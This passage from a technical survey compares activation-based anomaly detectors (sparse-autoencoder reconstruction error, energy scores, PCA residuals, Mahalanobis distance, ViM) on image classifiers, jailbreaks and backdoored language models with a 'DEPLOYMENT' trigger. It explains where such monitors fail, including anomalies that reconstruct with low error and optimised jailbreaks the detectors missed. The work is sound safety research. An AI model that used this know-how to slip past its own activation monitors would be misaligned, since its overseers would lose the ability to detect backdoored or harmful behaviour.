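If S perpendicular directions are active, shrinkage adds S × λ²/4 to the reconstruction error. At λ = 2, shrinkage alone would give a normal activation an error of 30 if it had 30 active latents, and 60 if it had 60. A long or complex input could therefore score higher because it contains more familiar features. The formula is a simplification, because real dictionary directions are not perpendicular and the encoder only approximates the best code. Top-k SAEs avoid this source of error because they have no L1 penalty.

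The encoder can also fail to find a good code even when the dictionary allows one. It computes every latent in one step from a single matrix multiplication, rather than searching for the combination with the lowest loss. It may activate two latents with similar directions where one would be enough, or leave out a latent that would have improved the reconstruction. These errors come from a weakness in the SAE and are not evidence about the model it is attached to.

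Some of the error is structured, meaning that it varies systematically with the activation. For example, if a model represents a quantity along a curve, a few straight directions can only approximate the curve, and the error rises and falls regularly along it. Two studies from 2024 found structured error. Wes Gurnee reported that replacing activations with their SAE reconstructions changed a language model's outputs more than adding random errors of the same size did. Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark, in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear function of the activation could predict much of the error.

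Both results concern SAEs of that period, and the amounts may differ for newer ones. If they still hold, the part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect the model's output, so it is a reasonable place to look for anomalies. But such errors would also occur on ordinary text, so a large error would not in itself be unusual. An operator could predict the size of the error for each activation and score only the excess, though none of the three 2026 studies described below did so.

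### Would a missing feature raise the error, and does sparsity help?

A common objection to using SAEs as anomaly detectors is that an SAE can't learn a latent for a particular anomaly without examples of it, which operators usually don't have. The usual reply is that the SAE doesn't need one, because if the model uses an important feature that the SAE's dictionary lacks, the SAE should reconstruct the activation unusually badly. The high error should then reveal an anomaly without identifying what it is.

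This works only if the missing feature is large compared with normal variation in the error. Suppose normal activations have a squared length of 100, and the SAE's squared reconstruction error averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2. A missing feature that raised the error by 1 would add half a standard deviation, too little to stand out, while one that raised it by 10 would add 5 standard deviations. A feature can strongly affect the model's output and still be a small part of the activation, so the error may not rise noticeably even when the missing feature is important.

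Even if a missing feature raises the error, it is unclear why a sparse autoencoder should detect it better than an ordinary one. The score uses the latents only to reconstruct the activation. Any other limit on how much information the middle layer can carry might work as well as sparsity, and an ordinary autoencoder may be easier to train. If so, an operator would choose an SAE only because one already existed for the model.

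A bottleneck autoencoder discards whatever lies off a low-dimensional surface, while an SAE discards whatever a few dictionary directions cannot express. If the model builds each activation from a few of many possible features, the SAE's restriction is closer to how normal activations vary. In the three-ray example, a top-k SAE could separate (3, 3) from the trusted activations, but a linear bottleneck could not. A nonlinear autoencoder with a one-number code could also have learned the three rays, so the SAE's advantage lies in how well its restriction fits the activations, and it depends on which anomalies the operator wants to find.

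A direct test of this would train an SAE and an ordinary autoencoder on the same activations and compare their errors on the same anomalies. None of the three 2026 studies includes that comparison. Chen and colleagues argue that standard autoencoders do badly because they impose one compressed representation on all the data. However, the two methods they cite for this, Deep SVDD and CVDD, score an activation by its distance from learned centres, not by its reconstruction error.

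An SAE may be more useful if the detector examines the latents themselves. An operator could train the SAE on trusted and untrusted data together, so that it might learn latents for unlabelled anomalies, and then check which latents are unusual on trusted data. The operator could also look for unusual combinations of active latents. Researchers have applied detectors to SAE latents in quirky models, and have trained SAEs on the differences between two models' activations. These approaches assume that latents correspond to the units in which the model computes, but a latent can be easy for people to interpret without corresponding to such a unit.

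### Combining the error with rare latents

Suresh and colleagues combined the error with the activity of the latents in what they call an energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and pᵢ is the fraction of training examples on which latent i is active. With natural logarithms, a latent active on 1 in 1,000 examples adds 6.9 per unit of its strength, and one active on 1 in 10 adds 2.2. A latent active on more than half of the training examples lowers the score. The second term therefore grows when many latents, especially rare ones, are strongly active.

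They tested the score on a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 that they had trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories that they expected to contain no typos. They trained an SAE on the model's activations for the same stories. The model read text one character at a time, so a typo could not change how the text was divided into tokens. They then added a single typo to a set share of the words by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one nearby on the keyboard, or changing capitals.

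At layer 6 of 8, putting a typo in every word increased the number of different latents active over a story by nearly 30%. To compare detectors, the researchers fitted a linear classifier to each score and used AUROC to measure how well it separated clean stories from corrupted ones. A linear classifier with one input can only keep or reverse the order of the scores, so the AUROC reflects the scores themselves.

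| Score | AUROC, typos in 20% of words | AUROC, typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score did best at both levels, but its lead over the Mahalanobis distance was small when there were many typos. At the 80% level, a threshold 2.5 standard deviations above the mean clean score flagged 98.2% of corrupted stories and 0.9% of clean ones. Raising the threshold to 3 standard deviations lowered these rates to 88.6% and 0.2%. Retraining the SAE from three random initializations gave nearly the same score distributions, even though SAEs trained this way learn different individual latents.

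Suresh and colleagues report no detection result for the error alone, but the formula allows a rough estimate of its share of the energy score. By the definition of s, the error term is at most 1 for half of the SAE's training activations. The mean energy score on clean stories was 527.9, and nearly all of this came from the latents unless some activations had errors hundreds of times the median. With typos in half the words, the mean rose by 40.8 to 568.7. For the error alone to explain that rise, it would have had to grow by an average of about 41 times the median. They state that both the error and the number of active latents increased with typos, and that scaling makes the two terms similar in size, but these figures suggest that most of the signal came from the latents.

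The anomalies in this test were unfamiliar content. Suresh and colleagues interpret the extra latents as spurious concepts that the model inferred, and say that their method extends the idea of unfamiliarity from the input to the model's internal processing. There is some evidence that typos affect processing. With typos in only 5% of the words in exam questions, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. But an altered spelling also gives the model something new to represent, and some of the extra latents may describe the spelling. The experiment changed content and processing together, so it cannot separate their effects on the score.

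The method also gave high scores to harmless changes of style. The mean energy was 558.0 for modern poetry and 600.4 for Shakespeare's plays, which scored higher than children's stories with typos in half their words. Scores for clean and corrupted stories overlapped more in Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data probably contained many typos, than in the small model. Llama's mean score rose from 771.8 to 858.9 when 80% of the words had typos.

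Jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model comply with requests it should refuse, gave a somewhat closer test of processing. The researchers ran 9,938 of them on Llama 3.1 8B and compared the 4,571 that worked with the 5,367 that the model refused. Both groups were adversarial prompts from the same collection, so the comparison was not simply between ordinary and strange text. Successful jailbreaks activated more latents at the last token of the prompt. Using only the number of additional latents, a one-class classifier, which learns a boundary around normal examples, correctly identified 67.4% of successful jailbreaks and 68.0% of failed ones. This beats the 50% expected by chance, but a detector that wrongly flags 32% of failed jailbreaks would be of little use alone. The result again came from latents, not the reconstruction error.

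### Scoring the latents without the error

Karmacharya and colleagues used reconstruction error only for training. Their method, called SAID, trains top-k SAEs on several layers of an image classifier and then discards the decoders. It stores the average latent vector for each class at each layer. For a new image, it takes the class that the classifier predicts and computes the cosine similarity between the image's latents and that class's average:

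sₗ(x) = (zₗ · μₗ)/(‖zₗ‖ ‖μₗ‖)

The final score is the mean of sₗ over the chosen layers, and a low value marks an anomaly. Cosine similarity compares the relative strengths of the latent vector's entries, regardless of the vector's overall size. It did better than the other distance measures they tried, and they suggest that the pattern of active concepts may matter more than their total strength.

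The normal images came from ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. The anomalies included unfamiliar plants and animals, textures, handwritten digits, clothing and medical images. A separate test used corrupted or stylised versions of familiar classes. On a vision transformer (a network with the same basic design as a language model), SAID had an average AUROC of 0.924 on the unfamiliar classes. The best of the seven other methods was the Mahalanobis distance, with 0.894, followed by VIM, which uses the PCA residual of the final features together with the classifier's outputs, with 0.893.

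The advantage nearly disappeared on ResNet-50, an older type of image network, where SAID scored 0.896 and VIM 0.893. When each method was set to accept 95% of normal images, SAID missed 30.5% of the anomalies and VIM missed 29.3%. SAID did worst on the dataset whose classes were closest to ImageNet's, where its AUROC was 0.643, compared with 0.725 for a method based on the classifier's outputs. It did best on content very unlike ordinary photographs, such as handwritten digits, where it reached 0.998.

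Part of the improvement came from using several layers. The nearest-neighbour method KNN also improved when given intermediate layers, with or without an SAE, although its final results remained below SAID's. All the anomalies were unfamiliar in class or appearance, and the classifiers had not been altered. The study therefore supports using SAE latents to recognise unfamiliar images, but it did not test the SAEs' reconstruction error or familiar images processed by an unfamiliar mechanism.

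Chen and colleagues developed a similar detector for language models, but found the signal in how strongly the latents activate. They recorded the activation at the last token of the model's own response and encoded it with an SAE trained on safe examples. They grouped the safe examples into 50 to 200 clusters and selected the 25 to 400 latents that were active most often across all of them. The score of a new activation is the sum of the absolute differences between its selected latents and the centre of the nearest cluster.

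Within each cluster, they compared the selected latents that were active on most safe examples with those active on most unsafe ones. They used the Jaccard index, which divides the number of latents in both sets by the number in either. The median was at least 0.94 on all six models, so almost the same latents were active in both cases, but at different strengths. This comparison could not find rare latents that only unsafe inputs activated, because the latents had been selected for being common on safe data. Scoring all 16,384 latents included the rare ones, but it improved the AUROC only on the smallest model, by 0.014, and lowered it by 0.119 and 0.090 on the two largest.

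This contrasts with the energy score, which gives rare latents the most weight. The findings may not contradict each other, because the two studies used different anomalies and measured different tokens. A typo adds something that was never in the stories, whereas a harmful response may combine common features in unusual amounts.

### Scoring the error after adapting the SAE

The second detector of Chen and colleagues is the only one in the three studies whose score is a reconstruction error alone. For each cluster of safe activations, it learns a mask that switches off latents the cluster does not need. On four of the six models, it also slightly adjusts the encoder and decoder for each cluster. The detector assigns a new activation to the nearest cluster and reconstructs it with that cluster's adapted SAE. The score is the length of the reconstruction error after whitening, a rescaling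 that gives less weight to directions in which the error normally varies a lot. Whitening makes the score closer to a Mahalanobis distance than the plain squared error is.

The safe data included school mathematics, programming problems, general instructions and harmless examples from the safety benchmarks. The roughly 314,000 unsafe examples per model covered harmful requests, hateful language and eight kinds of jailbreak. The table gives averages over the five models with at least 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the recall when the detector flags 5% of safe examples. A Gaussian mixture, one of the comparison methods, fits several overlapping Gaussian distributions to the safe activations and flags points where their combined density is low.

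| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Original activations | 0.893 | 0.477 |
| Gaussian mixture | Original activations | 0.903 | 0.607 |
| Distance between selected latents | SAE latents | 0.904 | 0.472 |
| Adapted SAE | Whitened reconstruction error | 0.909 | 0.615 |

The error-based detector scored highest on average, but only by 0.006 over the Gaussian mixture, which needs no SAE. The mixture did better on Qwen3 8B and GPT-oss 20B. A linear classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples scored between 0.972 and 0.993 on these five models, well above all the unsupervised detectors.

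Much of the error-based detector's performance depended on adjustments to the SAE's encoder and decoder. Without them, its average AUROC on the five models would have been about 0.858, below that of the Mahalanobis distance. But on GPT-oss 20B, the adjustments lowered the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.818, so Chen and colleagues left them out for that model. They chose the settings of every detector by AUROC, which requires labelled unsafe examples. They did not report results for the simplest form of the detector, the plain error of an SAE with no mask.

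Detection also depended on how long the SAE was trained. On Gemma 4 26B, training the SAE for 20 passes through the data instead of 10, with the same λ, raised the average number of active latents from 54 to 81 and lowered the AUROC of the latent-distance detector from 0.856 to 0.627.

### Harmless inputs from new domains

The unsafe examples in the main test differed from the safe ones in content. For the jailbreaks, the safe set contained the model's refusals and the unsafe set contained its compliant responses. The prompts were of similar kinds, but the responses were visibly different, and the activations came from the responses' last tokens. A detector could therefore separate the two sets by what the model had written, without detecting any unusual process behind it.

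Chen and colleagues then added two harmless datasets that the detectors had not seen. In one, the model chooses how an everyday description continues, and the other contains ordinary requests for help. The detectors were supposed to treat both as normal. The error-based detector's AUROC fell to between 0.308 and 0.476 across the six models, which is below chance, so harmful examples tended to have lower errors than harmless ones. The harmless group still included held-out examples of the familiar kinds, which the detector had ranked well, so its AUROC on the new datasets alone must have been even lower.

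The latent-distance detector had the same difficulty on most models, with an AUROC between 0.265 and 0.750. At a threshold that flagged 5% of familiar harmless examples, it flagged between 12% and 92% of new ones, depending on the model. It also missed jailbreaks optimised by an attacker who had full access to the model but did not try to lower the anomaly score. On Llama 3 8B, 49 of 50 such attacks succeeded, and the detector flagged none of them.

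A small amount of labelled data corrected most of the errors on the new harmless datasets. The researchers gave the detectors labels for 1% of the unsafe examples (about 3,100) and 1% of the new harmless ones (about 540), and rescaled the scores separately in each cluster. This helped because unsafe and new harmless examples mostly fell into different clusters. The AUROC of both detectors rose to at least 0.962 on every model. However, the labelled examples came from the same datasets as the test, so the experiment did not show how the rescaled detectors would perform on a new harmless domain without labels.

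## Why are some anomalies reconstructed well?

Scoring activations by reconstruction error relies on the assumption that a model fitted to normal data will rebuild only normal data well. *An Introduction to Autoencoders* (2022) gives the example of an autoencoder that is trained on handwritten digits and fails to rebuild a picture of a shoe. However, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes a clear gap between the errors of normal and anomalous inputs only as an ideal case.

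In the worst case Bouman and Heskes consider, an anomaly lies arbitrarily far from every training point, but its reconstruction error is no higher than the lowest error of any training point. No threshold could flag this anomaly without also flagging all the training data.

### Zero error far from the data

For PCA, such anomalies always exist, because the residual has no terms for the k directions that the detector keeps. A point has zero error if it is the mean plus any combination of those directions:

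a = μ + c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ

This holds however large the coefficients are.

We still need to show that a can be far from all the training points. By Pythagoras' theorem, a is at least as far from a training point as from that point's projection onto the retained directions. If a starts at the edge of the cloud of projections and moves outward, its distance from every projection grows without limit. The proof requires only a finite training set and at least one retained direction.

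In the earlier example with trusted variances of 100, 4 and 0.01, the point (500, 0, 0) lies 50 standard deviations from the mean along the first direction. With k = 1, its squared residual is 0, while trusted activations average 4.01. Its squared Mahalanobis distance is 2,500, far above the threshold of 11.3. A point with ordinary variation in the other two directions, such as (500, 2, 0.1), would have a squared residual of 4.01, the same as the trusted average.

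A distant anomaly escapes detection only if it lies almost exactly along the retained directions. At a distance of 500, tilting the point by 0.6 degrees towards the second direction would reach the detector's threshold of 26.5. At a distance of 50, it would take 5.9 degrees. If a detector kept 100 of 4,096 directions, a deviation in a random direction would have about 98% of its squared length in the residual. The failure therefore matters most when anomalies consist of familiar features at unusual strengths or in unusual combinations, and when attackers can search for inputs the detector misses.

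The same proof applies to a linear autoencoder if training has reached the best possible solution, where its error equals the PCA residual. Bouman and Heskes show in an appendix that adding constant terms to the encoder and decoder only reproduces the centring step of PCA.

An imperfectly trained network might reproduce only 98% of an activation's component along the first direction. Its squared error on (500, 0, 0) would then be 100, enough to flag the point. On (50, 0, 0) the error would be only 1, so the detector would still miss a point 5 standard deviations out.

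Bouman and Heskes prove that an autoencoder with ReLU units can reconstruct anomalies exactly, but only for a simple dataset in which both coordinates of every normal point are equal. One hidden unit can add the coordinates and a constant large enough to keep its input positive on all the training data. The ReLU then leaves the input unchanged, and the network reconstructs the training data exactly. It also reconstructs the anomaly (1000, 1000) exactly, because the unit's input is still positive there. For points far enough along the diagonal in the negative direction, the input is negative, so the ReLU returns zero and the reconstruction fails.

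They suggest that more complex ReLU autoencoders behave similarly beyond the edge of the data. Along any straight line leading away from the data in a direction v, the units eventually stop switching on or off, and from there the network computes a fixed linear map A plus a constant. The error then grows with the square of the distance unless Av = v, so it stays low indefinitely only in directions that A copies exactly. But if no units switch near the edge of the data, the map outside it is the same one that was trained to copy the nearest normal points. A may then copy some directions well enough to keep the error low over a long distance.

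### What the experiments found

Bouman and Heskes first trained nonlinear autoencoders on two-dimensional data so they could plot the error at every point. Each dataset formed one cluster, two clusters or a noisy parabola, and the autoencoders encoded each point as a single number. With ReLU units and one cluster, the error in a region well outside the data was lower than in much of the area the normal points occupied. The parabola produced similar regions, even with a larger network. With two clusters, the autoencoder also reconstructed points in the gap between them well.

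Sigmoid units, whose output levels off for large inputs, mostly avoided the problem outside the data. But when the data formed two clusters, the reconstruction error in a strip between them was lower than for many normal points. Replacing ReLU with sigmoid units therefore helps against distant anomalies but less against those between clusters. Sigmoid units also make deep networks harder to train.

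For the image test, Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with a two-number code on images of 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They then chose codes, decoded each into an image and measured how well the autoencoder rebuilt that image. One code outside the range of the training codes gave an image that resembled no particular digit. The autoencoder rebuilt this image with an error of 0.014, compared with at least 8.47 for every training image. An autoencoder trained on 0 and 1 rebuilt a mixture of the two digits with an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

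These comparisons favour the constructed images. Two numbers are too few to describe every detail of someone's handwriting, so real digits always have some reconstruction error. An image that the decoder made from two numbers has no other details to lose. The experiment shows that low-error anomalies exist, but not that they are common among naturally occurring anomalies. Another low-error region contained slanted 1s, which a user would probably accept as normal.

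The failures also depended on the choice of digits and the random starting weights, and some low-error regions vanished from one pass through the training data to the next. The problem is therefore hard to rule out, since a detector can perform well on every anomaly its operator has tried and still reconstruct others well. Bouman and Heskes recommend searching the code space for low-error points far from the training data, using gradient descent when the code is too large for a grid search. For a detector on network activations, the operator would also have to check whether any input makes the monitored model produce the activations this search finds, because the proofs cover every possible vector, including many that the model may never produce.

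### Normal activations with a high error

The opposite failure is a large reconstruction error on a harmless activation, which can happen because the activation is large. If the error is always 10% of an activation's length, the squared error is 1% of the squared length. An activation three times as long as usual then scores nine times as high, even though its proportional error is the same. The same effect can hide anomalies with small activations. Bouman and Heskes mention a 2022 proposal by Yibo Zhou that autoencoders rebuild some unfamiliar inputs well because these produce smaller activations than normal data.

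Dividing the squared error by the squared length would remove this effect, but an anomaly could then look normal if it also had an unusually large deviation along the retained direction. In the three-variance example with k = 1, the squared error of (0, 6, 0) is 100% of its squared length. For (50, 6, 0), it is only 1.4%, below the overall 3.9% for trusted activations.

Another cause is rarity. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, and a feature that appears with strength s on a fraction p of inputs contributes a variance of p(1 − p)s². A feature of strength 20 on 1 input in 10,000 contributes only 0.04, less than the 0.25 from a feature of strength 1 on half of all inputs. If PCA drops the rare feature's direction, the squared residual of every harmless input that contains the feature increases by about 400.

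The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. The feature adds about 10,000 to the squared distance, which is 400 divided by the variance of 0.04. A nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an activation by its distance to one of the closest trusted activations, may handle the feature better. About 10 of 100,000 trusted activations would contain the feature, so a new activation with it could have close neighbours.

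An input's complexity can also raise its error, as it does for sparse autoencoders. If an input combines more features than the code can represent, its reconstruction will lose some of them, even when all the features are familiar. A simple anomaly may therefore have a smaller error than a detailed normal input.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) reports two tests, with ink marks as the anomalies, in which PCA residuals tended to be lower for anomalies than for normal images. The residual had an AUROC of about 0.43 in both tests, while the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.80 and 0.52. In four tests with a ResNet-18 classifier on MVTec, a collection of industrial inspection photographs, the residual scored between 0.69 and 0.86 and beat the Mahalanobis distance every time, although only narrowly in one test.

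### Repairs

To catch distant points along a retained direction, several researchers have added a distance or density in the code space, which plays a similar role to the KL term of a variational autoencoder. For PCA, one such score is

‖x − x̂‖²/c + y₁²/λ₁ + … + yₖ²/λₖ

where c is the average variance along the dropped directions. In the three-variance example with k = 1, c is about 2, and (500, 0, 0) now scores 2,500. However, the point (0, 0, 0.5), which lies 5 standard deviations out along the third direction, scores only 0.12, because the formula gives both dropped directions the same scale. This repaired score is a Mahalanobis distance with a simplified covariance matrix, so fixing the first failure makes the reconstruction detector much more like its distance-based rival.

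Bouman and Heskes conclude from their experiments that distances and densities in the code space do not always help, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data. For example, the mixture of 0 and 1 came from a code at the border between the two classes. A single normal distribution fitted to two clusters has its highest density at the midpoint between them. A mixture model with one component per cluster can have low density in the gap, but only if the clusters are far enough apart.

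A memory module limits what the decoder can receive by replacing each new code with a blend of stored codes learned from normal data. If the stored codes ranged from −30 to 30, the reconstruction of (500, 0, 0) could extend no further than (30, 0, 0), and the squared error would be at least 470², or 220,900. But a blend of codes from two clusters could still reconstruct a point between them. Bouman and Heskes accept that a memory can limit reconstruction outside the data, though they say it severely reduces reconstruction quality and complicates training. Lower quality on normal inputs also makes subtle anomalies harder to see.

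Other repairs change the training. One method adds noise to normal inputs and trains the autoencoder to return the clean originals, so that it learns not to copy deviations. Bouman and Heskes call its benchmark results promising but point out that nobody has measured how much of the improvement comes from reduced reconstruction outside the training data. The normalised autoencoder, which Yoon and colleagues proposed in 2021, treats low error as high probability. Because total probability must equal 1, training has to raise the error elsewhere as it lowers the error on normal data. Bouman and Heskes cite this as a way to constrain reconstruction outside the training data, which plain autoencoders do not do. They did not test any of the repairs against each other.

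Fitting a separate PCA to each class helps detect anomalies that lie between clusters. A single PCA often keeps the direction that joins two class means, so it can reconstruct points halfway between them. A PCA fitted to one class keeps that direction only if the class itself varies along it. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used the PCA for the class the classifier predicted. This beat the single PCA in all 32 comparisons on convolutional image classifiers and in 26 of 32 on vision transformers. Language models have no such fixed classes, so an operator would have to group the activations first.

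### Joining the residual to the classifier's outputs

Image classifiers have provided the most extensive tests of PCA residuals on activations. The anomalies are usually photographs of things outside the classifier's list of classes, so these tests concern unfamiliar content. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, combined the residual with the classifier's logits, the raw scores that it gives to each class. Their score is equivalent to

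α‖r‖ − log(exp(l₁) + … + exp(l_C))

Here r is the PCA residual, measured from an origin that simplifies the logits rather than from the mean, and l₁, …, l_C are the logits for the C classes. The constant α scales the first term so that its average size on training data equals the average largest logit. An image scores high if it has a large residual or if no class receives a large logit. The second term alone is an existing detector called the energy score, which is unrelated to the energy score for sparse autoencoders described earlier.

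Wang and colleagues tested six ImageNet classifiers on four collections of unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC. They measured the Mahalanobis distance from the nearest class mean.

| Classifier | PCA residual | Mahalanobis distance | Energy | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 0.841 | 0.866 | 0.785 | 0.909 |
| RepVGG | 0.842 | 0.861 | 0.764 | 0.878 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.870 | 0.883 | 0.711 | 0.892 |
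| ViT | 0.929 | 0.960 | 0.949 | 0.962 |
| Swin | 0.929 | 0.922 | 0.878 | 0.941 |
| DeiT | 0.842 | 0.850 | 0.728 | 0.853 |

The residual alone did worse than the Mahalanobis distance on five of the six classifiers, while ViM did best on all six. ViM's combination helped most on BiT and hardly at all on ViT and DeiT. With BiT, the residual reached 0.977 on textures but only 0.768 on iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs. iNaturalist had the smallest average residual of the four collections. Wang and colleagues list such cases as a limitation of ViM.

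ViM can still miss anomalies that lie far out along a retained direction. Logits are linear functions of the activation, so moving out along such a direction raises the logit of any class whose weights point the same way. The residual stays at zero while the logit term lowers the anomaly score, so the point looks more normal the further out it goes. ViM does improve detection of anomalies for which no class has a high logit.

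Kernel PCA can detect distant points. It maps the activations nonlinearly and computes the PCA residual of the mapped points. With a Gaussian kernel, every mapped point has length 1, and points far apart in the original space become nearly perpendicular. A point far from all the trusted activations is then nearly perpendicular to everything the detector can reconstruct, so almost all of it stays in the residual. The exact method uses a matrix that compares every pair of trusted activations. This matrix has 1.6 billion entries for 40,000 samples, so large datasets need an approximation.

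### Where these detectors stand now

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's benchmark includes both kinds of PCA, ViM, and several distance-based scores. On vision transformers fine-tuned on four small or medium-sized image datasets, kernel PCA was the best detector in 22% of tests, and three other scores based on PCA residuals, including ViM, were best in another 34%. On convolutional networks, other detectors usually led. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect this difference to how tightly training had gathered each class's activations around a single point. Residuals did better on the transformers, where this clustering was weaker. But using such measurements to choose a detector for a new model worked well only between closely related convolutional networks.

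On ImageNet, however, kernel PCA was best in only 0.3% of cases across 47 classifiers and eight sets of unfamiliar images. Mahalanobis++, which scales every activation to length 1 before computing the Mahalanobis distance, was best in 34%, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was best in 6%.

Müller and Hein (2025) introduced this rescaling in *Mahalanobis++*. When they set each detector to accept 95% of normal images, their method missed on average 7 percentage points fewer anomalies than ViM across three classifiers. It also consistently beat two nearest-neighbour methods. Rescaling prevents normal activations from scoring high only because they are long. But it also gives an ordinary activation multiplied by 10 the same score as the original, so the detector cannot find anomalies that differ only in length.

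Whether residuals or distances appear to perform better depends largely on whether the distance uses rescaled activations. On a ResNet-50 classifier, *MahaVar* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.843 for ViM and 0.665 for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance. With rescaling, the distance usually scores higher. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reports 0.819 for Mahalanobis++, the rescaled version, and 0.769 for ViM on ResNet-18, and 0.882 and 0.872 on the newer ConvNeXt-B.

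Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) provide a harder test in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*. They found 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that were mislabeled and belonged to none of its 1,000 classes. These images came from the same collection as the normal ones, so a detector could not separate them by differences in how the two sets were gathered. The table averages the published results over eight classifiers. The relative version of Mahalanobis++ subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class mean.

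| Detector | AUROC | Anomalies missed when accepting 95% of normal images |
|---|---|---|
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 0.796 | 70.3% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.781 | 72.1% |
| ViM | 0.776 | 77.0% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.754 | 78.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.697 | 82.0% |

ViM remained competitive and missed the fewest anomalies with one classifier, DINOv2. Rozumnyi and colleagues did not test the PCA residual alone, so the result does not show how much of ViM's performance comes from the residual and how much from the logits. They also ran their most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, on 14 existing sets of unfamiliar images, where Mahalanobis++ missed the fewest anomalies on six sets and ViM on two.

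## How did reconstruction detectors compare with distance-based ones on backdoored models?

The Mahalanobis distance outperformed reconstruction detectors in most comparisons on backdoored models, but the ranking changed with the backdoor and with how thoroughly the model had learned it. Few researchers have tested reconstruction detectors on such models, and those who did mostly compared autoencoders or VAEs with the Mahalanobis distance on language models. These tests differ from the image benchmarks in the previous section, which used unaltered classifiers, so detectors could only succeed by recognising unfamiliar content. In a backdoored model, detectors could also pick up the second process that the trigger activates.

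### SafetyNet

For SafetyNet, Chaudhary and Barez fitted PCA, an autoencoder, a VAE and the Mahalanobis distance to normal last-token activations from layer 9. The backdoored Llama-3 8B, with 40,000 training samples, responds to the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT". The main results for Llama-2 7B use a different, smaller dataset of 2,840 samples, and an appendix adds results for that model on the "DEPLOYMENT" data. The table gives each detector's AUROC on ordinary backdoors.

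| Detector | Llama-2 7B, small dataset | Llama-2 7B, "DEPLOYMENT" | Llama-3 8B, "DEPLOYMENT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Autoencoder | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| VAE | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

In the main results, the autoencoder performs better on Llama-2 and the Mahalanobis distance performs better on Llama-3. The appendix results suggest that this difference depends more on the data than on the model, because the Mahalanobis distance performs better on both models when they share a trigger. On Llama-2 with the "DEPLOYMENT" data, the autoencoder's AUROC is below chance, so it tended to reconstruct backdoored activations more accurately than normal ones.

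The PCA row belongs with the distance-based detectors. In *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, a later version of the paper, Chaudhary and Barez describe a detector that projects each sample onto the top k directions and measures its distance from the mean there, not the residual outside those directions. In the three-variance example with k = 1, SafetyNet's PCA detector would give (50, 0, 0) a distance of 50 and (0, 6, 0) a distance of 0, whereas a residual detector would flag only the second point. The PCA detector's AUROC of 0.38 on Llama-3 is therefore not evidence of how well a residual detector would have worked.

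Chaudhary and Barez also report an "accuracy" for each detector. On Llama-3 it is 0.04 for PCA, 0.92 for the VAE, and 1.00 for both the autoencoder and the Mahalanobis distance. This figure is the recall on backdoored samples. It cannot be accuracy in the usual sense, because a detector that classified every sample correctly would have an AUROC of 1. A detector that flagged every input would also score 1.00, so the figure does not measure false alarms.

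The same applies to SafetyNet's ensemble. Its "accuracy" is 1.00 on Llama-3, but its AUROC is only 0.66, compared with 0.89 for the Mahalanobis distance alone. On Llama-2 with the "DEPLOYMENT" data, the ensemble's AUROC is 0.71 and the distance's is 0.85. The ensemble flags a sample if any of its four detectors does, so it catches everything that any of them catches but also includes all their false alarms.

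An ensemble that votes gives only a flag or no flag. For a detector of that kind, the AUROC reduces to a simple average:

AUROC = (recall + share of normal samples passed)/2

If the ensemble's AUROC was computed from its flags, a value of 0.66 with full recall on Llama-3 means that it flagged 68% of normal samples.

Chaudhary and Barez appear to have computed the AUROCs of the single detectors from binary flags as well. They report that the Mahalanobis detector on Llama-3 caught all the harmful samples and recognised 79% of the normal ones. Averaging these rates gives 0.895, close to the 0.89 in the table. For PCA on the small Llama-2 dataset, they report rates of 99.1% and 80%, which average to the published 0.90. For the Mahalanobis distance on that dataset, they report full recall with 25.5% false positives. With those rates, the AUROC would have to be at least 0.745, but the published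 value is 0.63. The average does match 0.63 if 25.5% is instead the share of normal samples that the detector passed.

On that reading, the Mahalanobis detector flagged about three-quarters of the normal samples in the small Llama-2 dataset. The sample size could explain this, because a threshold set on the fitting data would flag most new normal activations when there are fewer samples than coordinates. The autoencoder's large lead in this test may therefore come from a badly placed threshold and too little data rather than a better ranking of samples. On Llama-3, where data were plentiful, the same formula implies that the autoencoder flagged about 48% of normal samples at full recall, more than twice the Mahalanobis detector's 21%.

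All these calculations should be treated with caution because the paper's numbers are sometimes inconsistent. For example, the recall of PCA on Llama-3 activations is 0.04 in the main table but 94.5% in a figure caption.

The triggered and normal prompts in the "DEPLOYMENT" test also differ in topic, so a detector could separate them without reacting to the backdoor. The dataset comes from *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2024), whose backdoor is designed to make a model answer harmful requests. The triggered prompts are therefore harmful requests, while the normal data come from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. Harmful requests without the trigger, which the model refuses, would be a useful control. The trigger probably does add something beyond the topic, because triggered requests formed a separate cluster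 when Bailey and colleagues plotted activations from their own backdoored Llama-3 8B.

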